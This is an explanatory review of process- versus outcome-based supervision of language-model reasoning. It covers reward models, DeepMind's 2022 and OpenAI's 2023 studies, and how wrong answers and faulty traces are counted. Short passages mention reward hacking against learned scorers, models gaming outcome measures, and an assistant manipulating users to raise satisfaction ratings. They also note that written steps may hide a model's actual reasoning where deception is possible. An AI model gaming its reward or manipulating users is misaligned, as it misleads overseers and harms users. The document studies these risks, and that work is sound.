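# Scoring reasoning steps or scoring final answers: does step-level supervision reduce errors or move them?

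## How reasoning is scored and how its errors are counted

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece. On problems that take several steps, it usually does better when it writes out the steps before answering. The steps and the answer together form a reasoning trace. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) use the term in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* for all the reasoning text, including the last line, which in their arithmetic problems holds a single number.

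To improve a model's reasoning, developers can use outcome supervision, which gives feedback based only on whether the final answer is right, or process supervision, which gives feedback on each intermediate step. Answers are easier to check because a program can compare the model's number with the known one, whereas checking steps takes a reader who can follow the argument. Uesato and colleagues report that supervising the answer takes one to four tokens (word fragments) of label per question, compared with hundreds for a fully written solution.

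Process supervision is meant to reduce a model's mistakes by training it on its reasoning steps, but it might only move them. The model could reach more correct answers through invalid steps, or learn to write faulty steps that its scorer misses. Researchers therefore have to count errors in the answer and in the trace together to tell whether errors have been reduced or moved.

### Where the distinction comes from

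The vocabulary took shape in April 2022 in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay by Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) from Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant. They described a spectrum of systems. At one end, people break a task into parts they understand and supervise the reasoning directly; at the other, a training procedure tunes the whole system on its final results. They used the James Webb Space Telescope as an example of trust in a process. Engineers expected it to work because they understood the plan and the modules, even though they had no record of similar telescopes to go by.

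Stuhlmüller and Byun gave two reasons for preferring to supervise process rather than outcomes. Some tasks, such as forecasting over decades, never yield outcomes in time to train on. And a system that developers optimise for an outcome measure will eventually have an incentive to game it. They claimed almost no new ideas and gave Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato most of the credit for any new ones. Uesato became first author of DeepMind's 2022 comparison of the two approaches on grade-school mathematics. *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision* notes that the idea has since also been called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

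The essay's notion is stricter than a label on every step. Under it, a step must be approved because it is the right thing to do, regardless of the outcome. Uesato and colleagues point out that a person who marks intermediate steps may judge the steps themselves or may defer to how things turned out. Step labels can therefore carry outcome information, and those that researchers compute from final answers do so by design. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), distinguishes a step's correctness from its value, meaning its expected contribution to a right final answer. A correct step can have low value if it leads nowhere, and a wrong one can have high value if the model tends to recover from it.

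### Models that do the scoring

People cannot read every trace a model produces in training, so developers often train a second model to score them. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from final-answer labels to predict whether a solution is correct. A process reward model (PRM) learns from step labels to predict whether each step is correct. For a problem p and a trace τ with steps τ₁ to τₙ, the ORM returns one score for the whole trace, r = R(p, τ), and the PRM returns one for each step given the steps before it, rᵢ = R(p, τ₁ … τᵢ₋₁, τᵢ).

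Ranking whole solutions requires combining each solution's step scores into a single number. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) multiplies them, so a solution's score is the PRM's estimate of the probability that every step is correct. Ten steps scored at 0.95 each give a product of about 0.60. If one of those scores drops to 0.10, the product falls to about 0.06, so one low-scoring step is enough to give the whole solution a low score.

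What counts as one step is partly arbitrary. Lightman and colleagues trained their generator, the model that writes the solutions, to put each step on its own line. In *PROCESSBENCH*, a benchmark of 3,400 solutions with expert labels, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models broke up their solutions so unevenly that a language model had to redo the paragraphing before annotation. Moving the line breaks changes an average over steps much more than it changes whether a solution contains at least one wrong step, which is a good reason to count the solutions that contain an error.

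### What a score is used for

Liu and colleagues classify the uses of a reward model by the stage at which it is used. The simplest use, best-of-N selection, comes after training and does not change the generator. The generator writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Lightman and colleagues tested their reward models this way and graded each selected solution automatically by its final answer. Such results measure how often the selected answers are wrong, but not how many of the correct ones rest on faulty steps.

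A score can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. A common method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of solutions to the same problem and gives each an advantage, A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards), where r is the solution's reward. Training then raises the probability of solutions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

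*DeepSeekMath* describes GRPO with both kinds of supervision. With outcome rewards, every token in a solution receives the same advantage, so an error in a solution that reaches the right answer becomes more likely along with the rest of the solution. With process rewards, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that end at or after it, so a low reward for a bad step can reduce the probability of that step and of the text before it.

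The remaining use of the score is to select traces for a model to imitate. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, as *DeepSeekMath* defines it, samples solutions from a model, keeps those with correct answers and trains the model on them. Lightman and colleagues used such a filter to prepare their generator, but only to teach it the line-by-line format. A filter on answers cannot exclude a solution that has a wrong step but reaches the right answer. Uesato and colleagues had this problem when they trained from a model that had seen only a few worked examples. They did not reuse its early samples because these contained many faulty traces that they did not want the model to copy.

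A process reward model's success in one use is weak evidence that it will succeed in another. Liu and colleagues conclude that process reward models are often more effective than outcome reward models for selection and search when reliable step-level rewards are available, but that their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes do better.

### Labelling up to the first wrong step

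Anyone who labels steps must decide how to label those that follow a mistake. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, one step gives x = 2 when the correct value is 3. The algebra in later steps may be valid even though they use the wrong value, so it is debatable whether to call those steps correct.

Researchers usually avoid the question by looking only for the first wrong step. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first "major mistake", a step that states something incorrect or that the model would have to undo before it could reach the correct solution. They marked every step before it as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first mistake, which reduced the cost and made the comparison between step-level and final-answer supervision fairer. With this method, both give the same information about a correct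 solution, and step labels add only the location of the first mistake in an incorrect one.

In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe the first-error criterion as still widely adopted and state its logic formally. Let y = 1 if the trace up to step t contains an error and y = 0 otherwise. Then y can never fall as t grows, because a longer trace still contains any earlier error. Their main text covers only reasoning without self-correction.

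Many current models correct themselves. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a model using GRPO with rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. During training, the model began to re-examine its earlier steps, and its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. If such a model writes a wrong line, withdraws it and derives the right answer another way, everything after the wrong line still counts as incorrect under the convention, including the correction.

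In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) tested three open PRMs on two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. The solutions in one set had no wrong steps, while those in the other contained an error that a later step corrected. The best PRM judged 98% of the first set correct and 88% of the second. For the other two, the share fell from 93% to 59% and from 79% to 27%. Part of that drop is a matter of definition, since the labels train a PRM to flag wrong steps. Yang and colleagues propose different labels, which mark a step as incorrect if it builds on an earlier error ("error propagation") and as correct if it repairs the error or starts a new, valid approach ("error cessation").

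Labels computed from final answers have the opposite problem. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes how a wrong step can be labeled good because later steps correct the error and reach the right answer.

Reasoning models often write "wait", but it is unclear how much they repair their errors. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) planted a wrong first step in the reasoning of various models. Accuracy typically fell by only 3.7% to 11.4%, so the models must often have recovered. *First Try Matters* (2025) separates the reasoning before a model's first candidate answer from the reflection after it. It finds that training on reflection-rich traces helps by making the first candidate right more often, with no gain from error correction. The two findings are compatible if most useful repair happens before the model gives its first candidate answer.

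The simplest way to count errors is the strict rule, which treats a trace as faulty if any step is wrong, even if the model later retracts that step. This rule makes a model that frequently backtracks look worse than one that doesn't, so their trace errors are hard to compare.

### Answers against traces

Every solution has an answer that is right or wrong and a trace that is sound or faulty.

| | Sound trace (no wrong step) | Faulty trace (at least one wrong step) |
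|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | Sound solution | Hidden error |
| **Wrong answer** | Empty in strict logic | Visible error |

Uesato and colleagues give an example of a hidden error, where wrong reasoning leads to a right answer. The task is to find how many face masks a man uses every two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The model correctly found that he uses six masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got the correct answer, 12. Checking only the final answer would miss the error, and a pupil trying to learn from this solution would be worse off than with no explanation. Errors that lead to a wrong answer are easier to deal with, because a simple filter can remove them wherever the right answer is known.

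The lower left cell should be empty because valid steps from true premises cannot end in a false conclusion, and the answer is the last step. In practice, a few solutions fall there. The model may finish the derivation correctly and then copy out the wrong number, or give the right number in a form that the automatic grader rejects. It may also reason correctly about a different question from the one asked. Some judges would mark this as a wrong step, and the list of errors that Zheng and colleagues gave their annotators includes misunderstanding the problem's concepts. The judge may also have missed a mistake in the steps.

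Zheng and colleagues found this combination in fewer than 1% of cases, mostly on Olympiad-level problems, and discarded them. Their figure may be too low, because the annotators could see the reference answers and knew when there was an error to find. Judging steps was hard even with this help. The annotators had doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics, but the researchers still dropped about 30% of the solutions overall, mainly because no three of up to five annotators could agree on the first error.

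### The accounting

With the odd cell set aside, two published rates are enough to fill in the rest. Final-answer error is the share of all problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of faulty traces among the problems with a right answer. It follows that:

hidden error = (1 − final-answer error) × trace error

sound share = 1 − final-answer error − hidden error

A model that attempts 100 problems might get 30 wrong, 10 right with hidden errors in its reasoning, and 60 right with sound reasoning. Its trace error would be 10 out of the 70 right answers, or 14.3%. The table shows four ways a new training method might change this result.

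| | Wrong answers | Hidden errors | Sound solutions | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 10 | 60 | 14.3% |
| Reduction | 20 | 10 | 70 | 12.5% |
| Relocation | 20 | 20 | 60 | 25.0% |
| Part of each | 20 | 15 | 65 | 18.8% |
| Loss of hard problems | 45 | 5 | 50 | 9.1% |

In the second row, ten sound solutions replace ten wrong answers. In the third, the model also gives ten more right answers, but the number of sound solutions is unchanged. Someone who looked only at the answers could not tell these rows apart.

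Trace error alone can also mislead. In the last row it falls by a third, although the model produces ten fewer sound solutions. It falls because trace error counts only solved problems, and the model no longer solves some problems on which its reasoning had been shaky. In the fourth row, the model keeps all its old solutions and solves ten new problems, five of them soundly. Trace error rises to 18.8%, even though the model is now more useful.

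The fourth row is realistic, since newly solved problems tend to be the harder ones. Zheng and colleagues found faulty reasoning behind 3.5% of right answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and behind 18.8% on the competition problems of MATH. The figures were 32.2% and 51.8% on two Olympiad-level sets. The rate rose with difficulty for every model they sampled. A model that starts solving harder problems will therefore have a higher rate of hidden errors, even if its reasoning on the old problems is just as good as before.

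These totals don't show how results changed on individual problems. A move from 30/10/60 to 20/20/60 may mean that ten wrong answers turned into hidden errors, or that ten became sound while ten formerly sound solutions gained hidden errors. Only per-problem results would show which. The inputs are also noisy. Uesato and colleagues had raters judge 200 right-answer solutions per model, so a trace error of 10% has a standard error of about two percentage points. Disagreement between raters can matter far more. For one of their models, trace error is 7.9% if both raters must find a mistake and 31.7% if one is enough. Small differences in hidden error between two training methods mean little on data like these.

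### Errors that neither count catches

Trace error records only whether a trace contains a mistake, so it cannot show a change in the kind of mistake. Zheng and colleagues gave their annotators a list of errors covering wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misapplied concepts and missing justifications, but did not require them to record which kind they found. If training replaced arithmetic errors with unjustified steps, the rate could stay the same.

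Errors can also move into steps that the scorer wrongly rates as good, because training against a reward model favours whatever that model rates highly. Raising the reward without doing better at the task is called reward hacking, and DeepSeek-AI cite it as a reason for not using learned outcome or step reward models on their reasoning problems. If the same PRM is used both to train a model and to count its wrong steps, the count leaves out the wrong steps that the PRM rates as good. A measured fall in trace error is therefore stronger evidence of improvement when the judge was not used in training.

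Finally, Uesato and colleagues caution that written steps do not necessarily represent a model's internal reasoning, most of which takes place in the network's activations. They add that this matters most where deception is possible. They also expect mathematics to be a favourable case for outcome supervision, since a wrong step there usually leads to a wrong answer. In other tasks, bad conduct can help a model earn a high rating, as when an assistant raises its users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them.

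## DeepMind's 2022 comparison on grade-school mathematics

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained one language model in several ways, some based on final answers and some on reasoning steps, and had people count the faulty traces as well as the wrong answers. They call it the first comprehensive comparison of the two approaches on a natural-language task. Newer models have long since overtaken theirs. Their base model, with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and only five worked examples in its prompt, got 41.5% of the test problems wrong even when answers were chosen by a vote over 96 attempts at each problem. In a workshop version of the paper, *Solving Math Word Problems with Process-based and Outcome-based Feedback*, they note that another team had reported an error rate of 23.3% for Codex, a model better suited to mathematics. The comparison remains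 useful because it gives the rates of wrong answers and faulty traces for ten combinations of training and selection, all built on the same base model.

The problems come from GSM8K, a set of word problems with whole-number answers and human-written solutions. The researchers used 7,118 problems for training, 256 for validation and 1,319 for testing.

### Training on steps, answers and scores

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given text, in this case the human-written solutions in GSM8K. The model therefore learned from every step, and Uesato and colleagues count this as process supervision. They stopped training after slightly more than two passes through the data, when the model's predictions on the validation problems began to get worse.

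All the other methods use expert iteration, a simple form of reinforcement learning (RL). The current model writes many solutions, a filter picks out the better ones, and the researchers fine-tune the model on those before repeating the cycle. The methods differ in the filter:

- Final-answer RL samples 96 solutions per problem and filters out those with a wrong answer.
- ORM-RL samples 96 solutions and keeps the one that an outcome reward model scores highest.
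- PRM-RL samples 96 candidates for the next step, keeps the one that a process reward model scores highest, and continues from there until it reaches an answer or 15 steps.

Training could start from the SFT model or from the base model with five worked examples in its prompt, a setup the researchers call "few-shot". Those five examples contain the only human-written steps that the few-shot versions use. Few-shot plus final-answer RL is therefore the most outcome-based method in the study, and SFT without any RL is the least.

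The two reward models learned from very different amounts of data. For the ORM, the researchers labelled every step of a solution according to whether that solution reached the right answer. A program can assign these labels, and 96 solutions for each training problem would come to about 683,000 solutions. For the PRM, people labelled 9,856 steps in 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. Because their budget was limited, the researchers chose problems that the SFT model usually got wrong. They also started the PRM from the trained ORM's parameters because the human-labelled set was so small. Their PRM is thus an ORM with some extra training on steps, and they used it only with models that had already learned from human traces, so no result in the study shows the effect of step labels alone.

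At test time, each system generated 96 solutions and submitted one. Without a reward model, the researchers used majority voting, which finds the most common answer and picks a random solution that gives it. With a reward model, they added up the scores of the solutions that gave each answer, chose the answer with the highest total, and submitted its highest-scoring solution. A reward model can therefore lower trace error by picking a better trace for the same answer, without changing how the system generates solutions.

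### Judging the steps

For each of the ten combinations, two raters examined solutions to 200 problems that the system had answered correctly. The raters saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake if they found one. The researchers had tested 91 candidate raters and accepted the 21 who judged at least three of four sample solutions correctly.

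Even these raters were less consistent when judging the reasoning behind right answers. On the solutions labelled for training, many of which had wrong answers, they agreed on the first incorrect step 92% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance from 0 for none to 1 for perfect, was 0.915. On the evaluation solutions, they agreed 87% of the time on whether the trace was correct, but kappa was only 0.34, because most of these traces were good and two raters would often agree by chance. Uesato and colleagues explain that a solution with a wrong answer often has a clear mistake, whereas a flaw behind a right answer can be subtler.

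The paper prints five randomly chosen trace errors from the few-shot model trained with final-answer RL, and they vary in seriousness. In one, a baker wants to sell 120 crates of bread and sells 65, so he falls short by 55. The model wrongly adds up the sales to 55 and subtracts this from 120 to get 65. It then treats 65 as the number sold and subtracts that from 120, which gives the right answer, 55. In another, the rater objected only to a blank line before the final answer, and the researchers would have called the solution correct. The trace errors counted in this study therefore include some harmless formatting oddities.

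### Both errors together

The table gives the published error rates, and its last two columns give shares of all problems calculated from those rates. The brackets show the trace error if both raters must find a mistake and if one is enough.

| Training | Selection | Wrong answers (%) | Trace error (%) | Hidden errors (%) | Sound solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot + final-answer RL | Majority | 23.5 | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) | 15.1 | 61.4 |
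| SFT | Majority | 22.3 | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) | 8.9 | 68.8 |
| SFT + final-answer RL | Majority | 20.2 | 12.1 (4.6–19.6) | 9.7 | 70.1 |
| Few-shot + final-answer RL | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) | 10.3 | 73.1 |
| SFT | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) | 3.7 | 81.5 |
| SFT + final-answer RL | ORM | 14.2 | 3.7 (0.5–6.9) | 3.2 | 82.6 |
| SFT | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) | 3.0 | 82.9 |
| Few-shot + ORM-RL | ORM | 13.8 | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) | 4.7 | 81.5 |
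| SFT + ORM-RL | ORM | 12.7 | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) | 3.0 | 84.3 |
| SFT + PRM-RL | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) | 3.3 | 83.8 |

The first two rows are the clearest comparison of outcome and process supervision. Their wrong-answer rates differ by 1.2 percentage points, about 16 test problems, which could easily be chance. But the model trained on final answers has hidden errors on 15.1% of problems, compared with 8.9% for the model trained on human steps. Training on steps reduced the total number of errors here, since it lowered hidden errors without raising wrong answers.

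The raters disagreed enough that the ranges for the two models overlap, but SFT has the lower trace error whether both raters must object or one is enough. With 200 solutions per model, the gap between the averages is about 2.3 standard errors, which is reasonable evidence of a real difference but poor evidence of its exact size.

It is harder to say whether training on answers created hidden errors, because the researchers did not measure trace error for the few-shot model before RL. That model got 41.5% of problems wrong, so at most 58.5% of its solutions could have been sound. After final-answer RL, the estimate is 61.4%. By these figures, the training increased the share of sound solutions and did not only turn wrong answers into hidden errors. But if one rater's objection is enough to reject a trace, the sound share after training falls to 52.2%, and the comparison can't show whether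 the share rose.

Adding final-answer RL to the SFT model gives only weak evidence of relocation. With majority voting, wrong answers fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, while hidden errors rose from 8.9% to 9.7%. Uesato and colleagues take this as support for the view that outcome-based training can find right answers for wrong reasons, though they note that the rise was not statistically significant. When an ORM selects the solutions, hidden errors are instead slightly lower after final-answer RL than before it.

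Reward models made a much larger difference. Using the ORM to select among the SFT model's solutions reduced wrong answers from 22.3% to 14.8% and hidden errors from 8.9% to 3.7%. The PRM did better on both, but by margins too small to mean much.

ORM-RL also worked well without human traces. The few-shot model trained this way reached 81.5% sound solutions, the same share as the SFT model with ORM selection. Its only supervision, apart from the five examples in the prompt, was whether answers were right. So the answer labels alone can't explain the high rate of hidden errors under final-answer RL, which also depends on how the training uses those labels.

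The last two rows differ by 0.2 points in wrong answers, or about three test problems. This doesn't show that step labels add nothing, because the PRM had far fewer labelled solutions and choosing one step at a time can itself add errors. In a separate test, selecting steps rather than whole solutions raised final-answer error by about one point with the PRM and three with the ORM. Sometimes all the candidates for a step made the same mistake, so there was no good one to choose. OpenAI later trained a PRM on many more step labels, and *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* calls it "much more reliable".

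The researchers ran each RL method for five rounds and kept the model with the lowest error on the test problems, which slightly favours the RL rows of the table over plain SFT. The table's results are for systems that write 96 solutions to every problem. When each model instead wrote one solution, always choosing the likeliest next token, few-shot plus final-answer RL did better than SFT, getting 36.4% of answers wrong compared with 41.1%, but there are no trace-error figures for that setting.

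### How each method treats the face-mask solution

The face-mask solution described earlier came from the few-shot model trained with final-answer RL. Uesato and colleagues call it "lemon-picked", meaning they chose it as a bad case. Both of its equations are right, and only the wording of the second step is wrong.

The human labelling rule marks the first step as correct and every later step as incorrect, whereas the rule for training the ORM marks every step as correct because the final answer is correct.

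Final-answer RL keeps this solution and trains the model on it, which makes similar nonsense more likely in the next round. ORM-RL keeps it only if it scores higher than the other 95 attempts. Another attempt might have the same equations with a sensible explanation, and an ORM that has learned to recognise good steps should score that attempt higher. PRM-RL would compare candidates for the second step, so it could drop the bad sentence before reaching a final answer.

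### The fall from 14.0% to 3.4%

The abstract of the DeepMind paper reports that reasoning error among solutions with correct final answers fell from the previous best of 14.0% to 3.4%. Neither figure supports attributing the fall to process supervision, although Synced's *DeepMind Studies Process- vs Outcome-based Model Supervision* (2022), an article on a technology news site, credits it to "the process-based method".

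The paper's table lists the 14.0% under earlier work on PaLM, not under DeepMind's model with outcome supervision. PaLM is a Google model with 540 billion parameters that was given a few worked examples and no training on GSM8K. The number probably comes from a small check by Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They read 50 solutions with right answers from LaMDA, a different Google model, and found seven imperfect ones, which is 14%. Most of the seven had only minor flaws, such as an equation with a part left out or a true but irrelevant statement. Wei and colleagues counted only one or two as right by luck (their main text and appendix differ). Counting only those would make the starting figure 2% or 4%.

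The model with the 3.4% trace error was SFT plus ORM-RL. It learned from human traces, so process supervision contributed to the result, but its reward model learned only from answer labels. The version with a PRM had a trace error of 3.8%. In their conclusion, Uesato and colleagues attribute the 3.4% to SFT with PRM selection and give 12.7% for its outcome-based counterpart, but their table lists 3.5% and 12.4% for these two models.

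A fairer comparison uses the same kind of selection on both sides. When an ORM selected the solutions, trace error was 12.4% for few-shot plus final-answer RL and 4.4% for SFT. Hidden errors occurred in 10.3% and 3.7% of all problems, respectively.

### Why an answer-trained scorer penalised bad steps

Uesato and colleagues compared the ORM's predictions with human step labels and with outcome labels on 162 solutions, which had 913 steps. Although the ORM had been trained only on outcome labels, its predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time and the outcome labels 77% of the time.

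Part of this could come from how outcome labels work. Suppose a solution has three good steps and then a bad one that leads to a wrong answer. All four steps get an outcome label of incorrect, while human annotators mark the first three as correct. An ORM given only the first step can't predict that the fourth will be wrong, so it may well rate the first step as correct and match the human label.

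The researchers also made the comparison on the last step alone, where no later steps remain to be predicted. At that step, the two labels differ only if the answer is right but the trace is faulty, which is a hidden error. The ORM still agreed more with the human labels, so it must have given low scores to some solutions that would have been labeled correct under its training rule. Only the hidden errors among the 162 solutions can separate the two labels, so the result rests on few examples.

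The researchers' explanation is that recognising a correct step is easier for the ORM than working out the answer. In GSM8K, faulty steps usually lead to wrong answers, so the quality of the steps is a good guide to the label. The fall in trace error supports this explanation. Selection by the ORM reduced it from 11.4% to 4.4% for the SFT model, even though trace error is measured only on solutions with right answers. A scorer that checked just the final number would give all solutions with the same number the same score, and would therefore choose among their traces at random.

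This may also be why ORM-RL produced fewer hidden errors than final-answer RL. With ORM selection in both cases, the few-shot model's trace error was 5.5% after ORM-RL and 12.4% after final-answer RL. The final-answer filter checks each solution separately and accepts any with the right answer, even if a step is faulty. The ORM is trained on many solutions, including some where the same kind of faulty step led to a wrong answer, so it can give a lower score to a solution that contains such a step but still reaches the right answer.

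Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may hold only in mathematics. It may depend on how much harder it is for the scorer to find the answer without the steps, and on how rarely wrong steps lead to right answers. Wrong steps are more likely to lead to right answers on multiple-choice questions, where a model can pick the right option by luck. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, checked 50 right answers to multiple-choice questions about common sense and found incorrect reasoning behind 22% of them. An ORM trained on such questions would be less likely to penalise a bad step, because the answer would more often be right anyway.

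### Declining to answer

A reward model's score can also be used to decide when a system should not answer. Uesato and colleagues let the system abstain when the selected solution scored below a threshold. For the SFT model with PRM selection, abstaining on 30% of problems reduced the error rate on answered problems from 14.1% to 2.7%, and abstaining on half reduced it to 1.5%.

The 2.7% is a share of the answered problems, so out of 1,000 problems the system would give about 19 wrong answers instead of 141. It would leave 300 unanswered, including about 178 that it would have got right. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. It might suit a tutoring program, since a pupil can ask a teacher instead.

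Training on human traces made abstention more effective. At the same 30% abstention rate, error fell by a factor of about five for the SFT model with either reward model, but only about three for few-shot plus final-answer RL. The researchers suggest that a scorer's confidence is more accurate when the steps are more reliable, though they say this needs more investigation. They measured only final answers in this test, so the share of hidden errors among the answered problems is unknown.

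### Harder problems and other tasks

The researchers also tested their models, without further training, on 633 pre-algebra problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. The six versions they list got between 63.2% and 67.7% wrong, with no clear pattern by type of supervision. Raters did not check the traces, so the experiment can't show whether SFT's advantage in hidden errors would hold on harder problems.

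A later experiment gives some reason for doubt. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used iGSM, a synthetic set of grade-school problems that records which quantities each solution needs, so a program can check every step without the disagreement that arises between raters. They trained a small model only on valid traces, for problems with up to 15 operations. On problems of that length, a right answer almost always came with a valid trace. On the hardest problems, with 23 operations, the model got 58.0% of the answers right, but 31.6% of those had invalid traces. The model therefore reached the right answer through an invalid trace on about 18% of the hardest problems and solved about 40% soundly. More than half of the invalid traces had correct arithmetic and failed only because they used the wrong quantities.

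A model is more likely to reach the right answer by luck in iGSM than in GSM8K. All arithmetic in iGSM is modulo 23, so there are only 23 possible answers, and a program that always answered zero would be right about 15% of the time. Even so, the result shows that learning from perfect steps does not guarantee sound reasoning on problems longer than those in training.

Some of the proposed benefits of process supervision cannot be tested with word problems. For example, Uesato and colleagues argue that it removes an incentive for a system to tamper with its own feedback, but a model that only writes solutions to arithmetic problems has no opportunity to tamper.

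## OpenAI's 2023 reward model trained on 800,000 step labels

In DeepMind's study, solutions chosen with a process reward model (PRM) had almost the same rate of wrong answers as those chosen with an outcome reward model (ORM). In May 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger generator, harder problems and about 80 times as many human step labels. Their PRM selected right answers clearly more often than their ORM.

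The researchers started all their large models from the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained only to predict the next token. They trained the generator further only to write solutions in a line-by-line format, so the study compares ways of choosing among solutions, not ways of training a model to write them.

The problems came from MATH. The researchers used about 12,000 for training, including 4,500 from the original test set, and kept 500 for testing. Those 500 later became a standard benchmark, MATH-500, which is too easy for current models. *MATH 500*, a leaderboard by the evaluation company Vals AI (2026), lists Gemini 3 Pro first with 96.4%, and the company no longer runs the test on new models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examines a leaderboard on which the top models all score between 98.2% and 99.2%, too close together to rank.

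### Collecting the labels

Labellers saw a problem, its correct final answer and a solution from the generator. They did not see a reference solution, which might have biased them towards one way of solving the problem. They labelled each step positive, neutral or negative. In the labelling instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress, and every other step is negative. A correct step can therefore be labelled negative if it is unreasonable. The paper's main text describes the neutral label slightly differently, as marking ambiguous steps, such as a valid but poor suggestion.

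One solution in the dataset is for the problem of finding the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The labeller marked its first two steps neutral because they only restate the task and propose a method. The third step wrongly factors 200,000 as 2⁹ × 5⁴ instead of 2⁶ × 5⁵, so the labeller marked it negative. The other thirteen steps have no label.

In the first phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, labellers rated several alternatives for each step and could write their own if all were bad. This was slow and repetitive. In the second phase, the generator wrote whole solutions in advance, and labellers stopped at the first negative step.

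In the second phase, the researchers also switched to showing people "convincing wrong-answer solutions", which had a wrong final answer but a high score from their best PRM so far. Unless the automatic grader had misread the answer, each of these contained a mistake that the PRM had missed. A random sample would have included many solutions with obvious mistakes, which are of little use for training a reward model. The researchers selected solutions this way in ten rounds, retraining the PRM between rounds.

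As a result, only 14.2% of the labelled solutions ended in a right answer, although 73.1% of the labelled steps were correct. Selecting for wrong answers also left out most hidden errors, which occur in solutions that end in a right answer. The PRM therefore had to learn to recognise bad steps mainly from solutions where they led to a wrong answer.

Before the second phase, OpenAI tested each labeller on 30 solutions and accepted those who agreed with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. In total, OpenAI collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After the researchers removed quality-control labels and unfinished tasks, about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained for training. OpenAI released the dataset as PRM800K.

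### Turning step probabilities into a score

A solution's score is the product of its step probabilities. Multiplying makes sense because labelling stops at the first mistake, so the PRM is trained on a step only when all the earlier steps were acceptable. It therefore estimates the chance that a step is correct given that the steps before it are.

Multiplying the step probabilities favours short solutions. Five steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.77, while 20 steps at 0.97 each give 0.54. If the score were the lowest step probability, the longer solution would score higher. Lightman and colleagues tried both rules, each with neutral steps counted as correct and as incorrect. The four versions solved between 77.4% and 78.2% of the test problems, a difference of four problems. They used the product with neutral steps counted as correct, which did best.

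Length may matter more for models that write long traces. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions about step-score errors, the expected squared error in the logarithm of a PRM's score grows at least linearly with the number of steps. For an ORM, which has no step scores to combine, the paper derives a limit on this error that does not depend on length.

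### Results on MATH and on new exams

The generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 test problems, and each reward model picked one solution per problem. Lightman and colleagues report that the PRM's choice had the right answer on 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM's choice and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM's lead grew as the number of solutions per problem increased.

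When the researchers divided the problems into five groups by how often the generator solved them, the process reward model (PRM) outperformed the outcome reward model (ORM) in every group. In the easiest group, having more solutions to choose from made the ORM slightly worse but not the PRM, because the larger pool contained more wrong solutions that the ORM could mistakenly rank highest.

The PRM also made mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball to hers. The task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The generator counted five ways to exchange balls of the same colour, but did not account for Bob having two balls of that colour to choose from. It answered 1/6 instead of 1/3, and the PRM did not detect the error.

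The two reward models learned from different solutions, so the results on MATH do not isolate the effect of step labels. The PRM learned mostly from convincing wrong solutions. The ORM learned from 100 random solutions per problem, a training set about ten times larger. Lightman and colleagues thought that PRM800K's solutions alone would make a poor training set for an ORM, since so few of them had right answers. They tried mixing in random solutions, but the ORM did not improve. Some of the PRM's lead may therefore come from how the researchers chose its solutions.

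Another concern was that GPT-4 might have seen some of the MATH problems in its pretraining data. The researchers therefore tested the same reward models on exams released after OpenAI had compiled that data. These were AP exams, which cover advanced high-school courses in the United States, and the AMC, a mathematics competition. Each method chose from 100 solutions per problem.

| Exam | Problems | ORM (%) | PRM (%) | Majority vote (%) |
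|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9 | 86.7 | 80.0 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9 | 80.0 | 71.7 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8 | 86.7 | 82.2 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1 | 53.2 | 32.8 |
| All | 234 | 63.8 | 72.9 | 61.3 |

The PRM did best on every exam. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams and came out ahead overall only because of the AMC. The individual exams are small, so the total is the more reliable figure. (The paper's text mentions 224 questions, but the numbers in its table add up to 234.)

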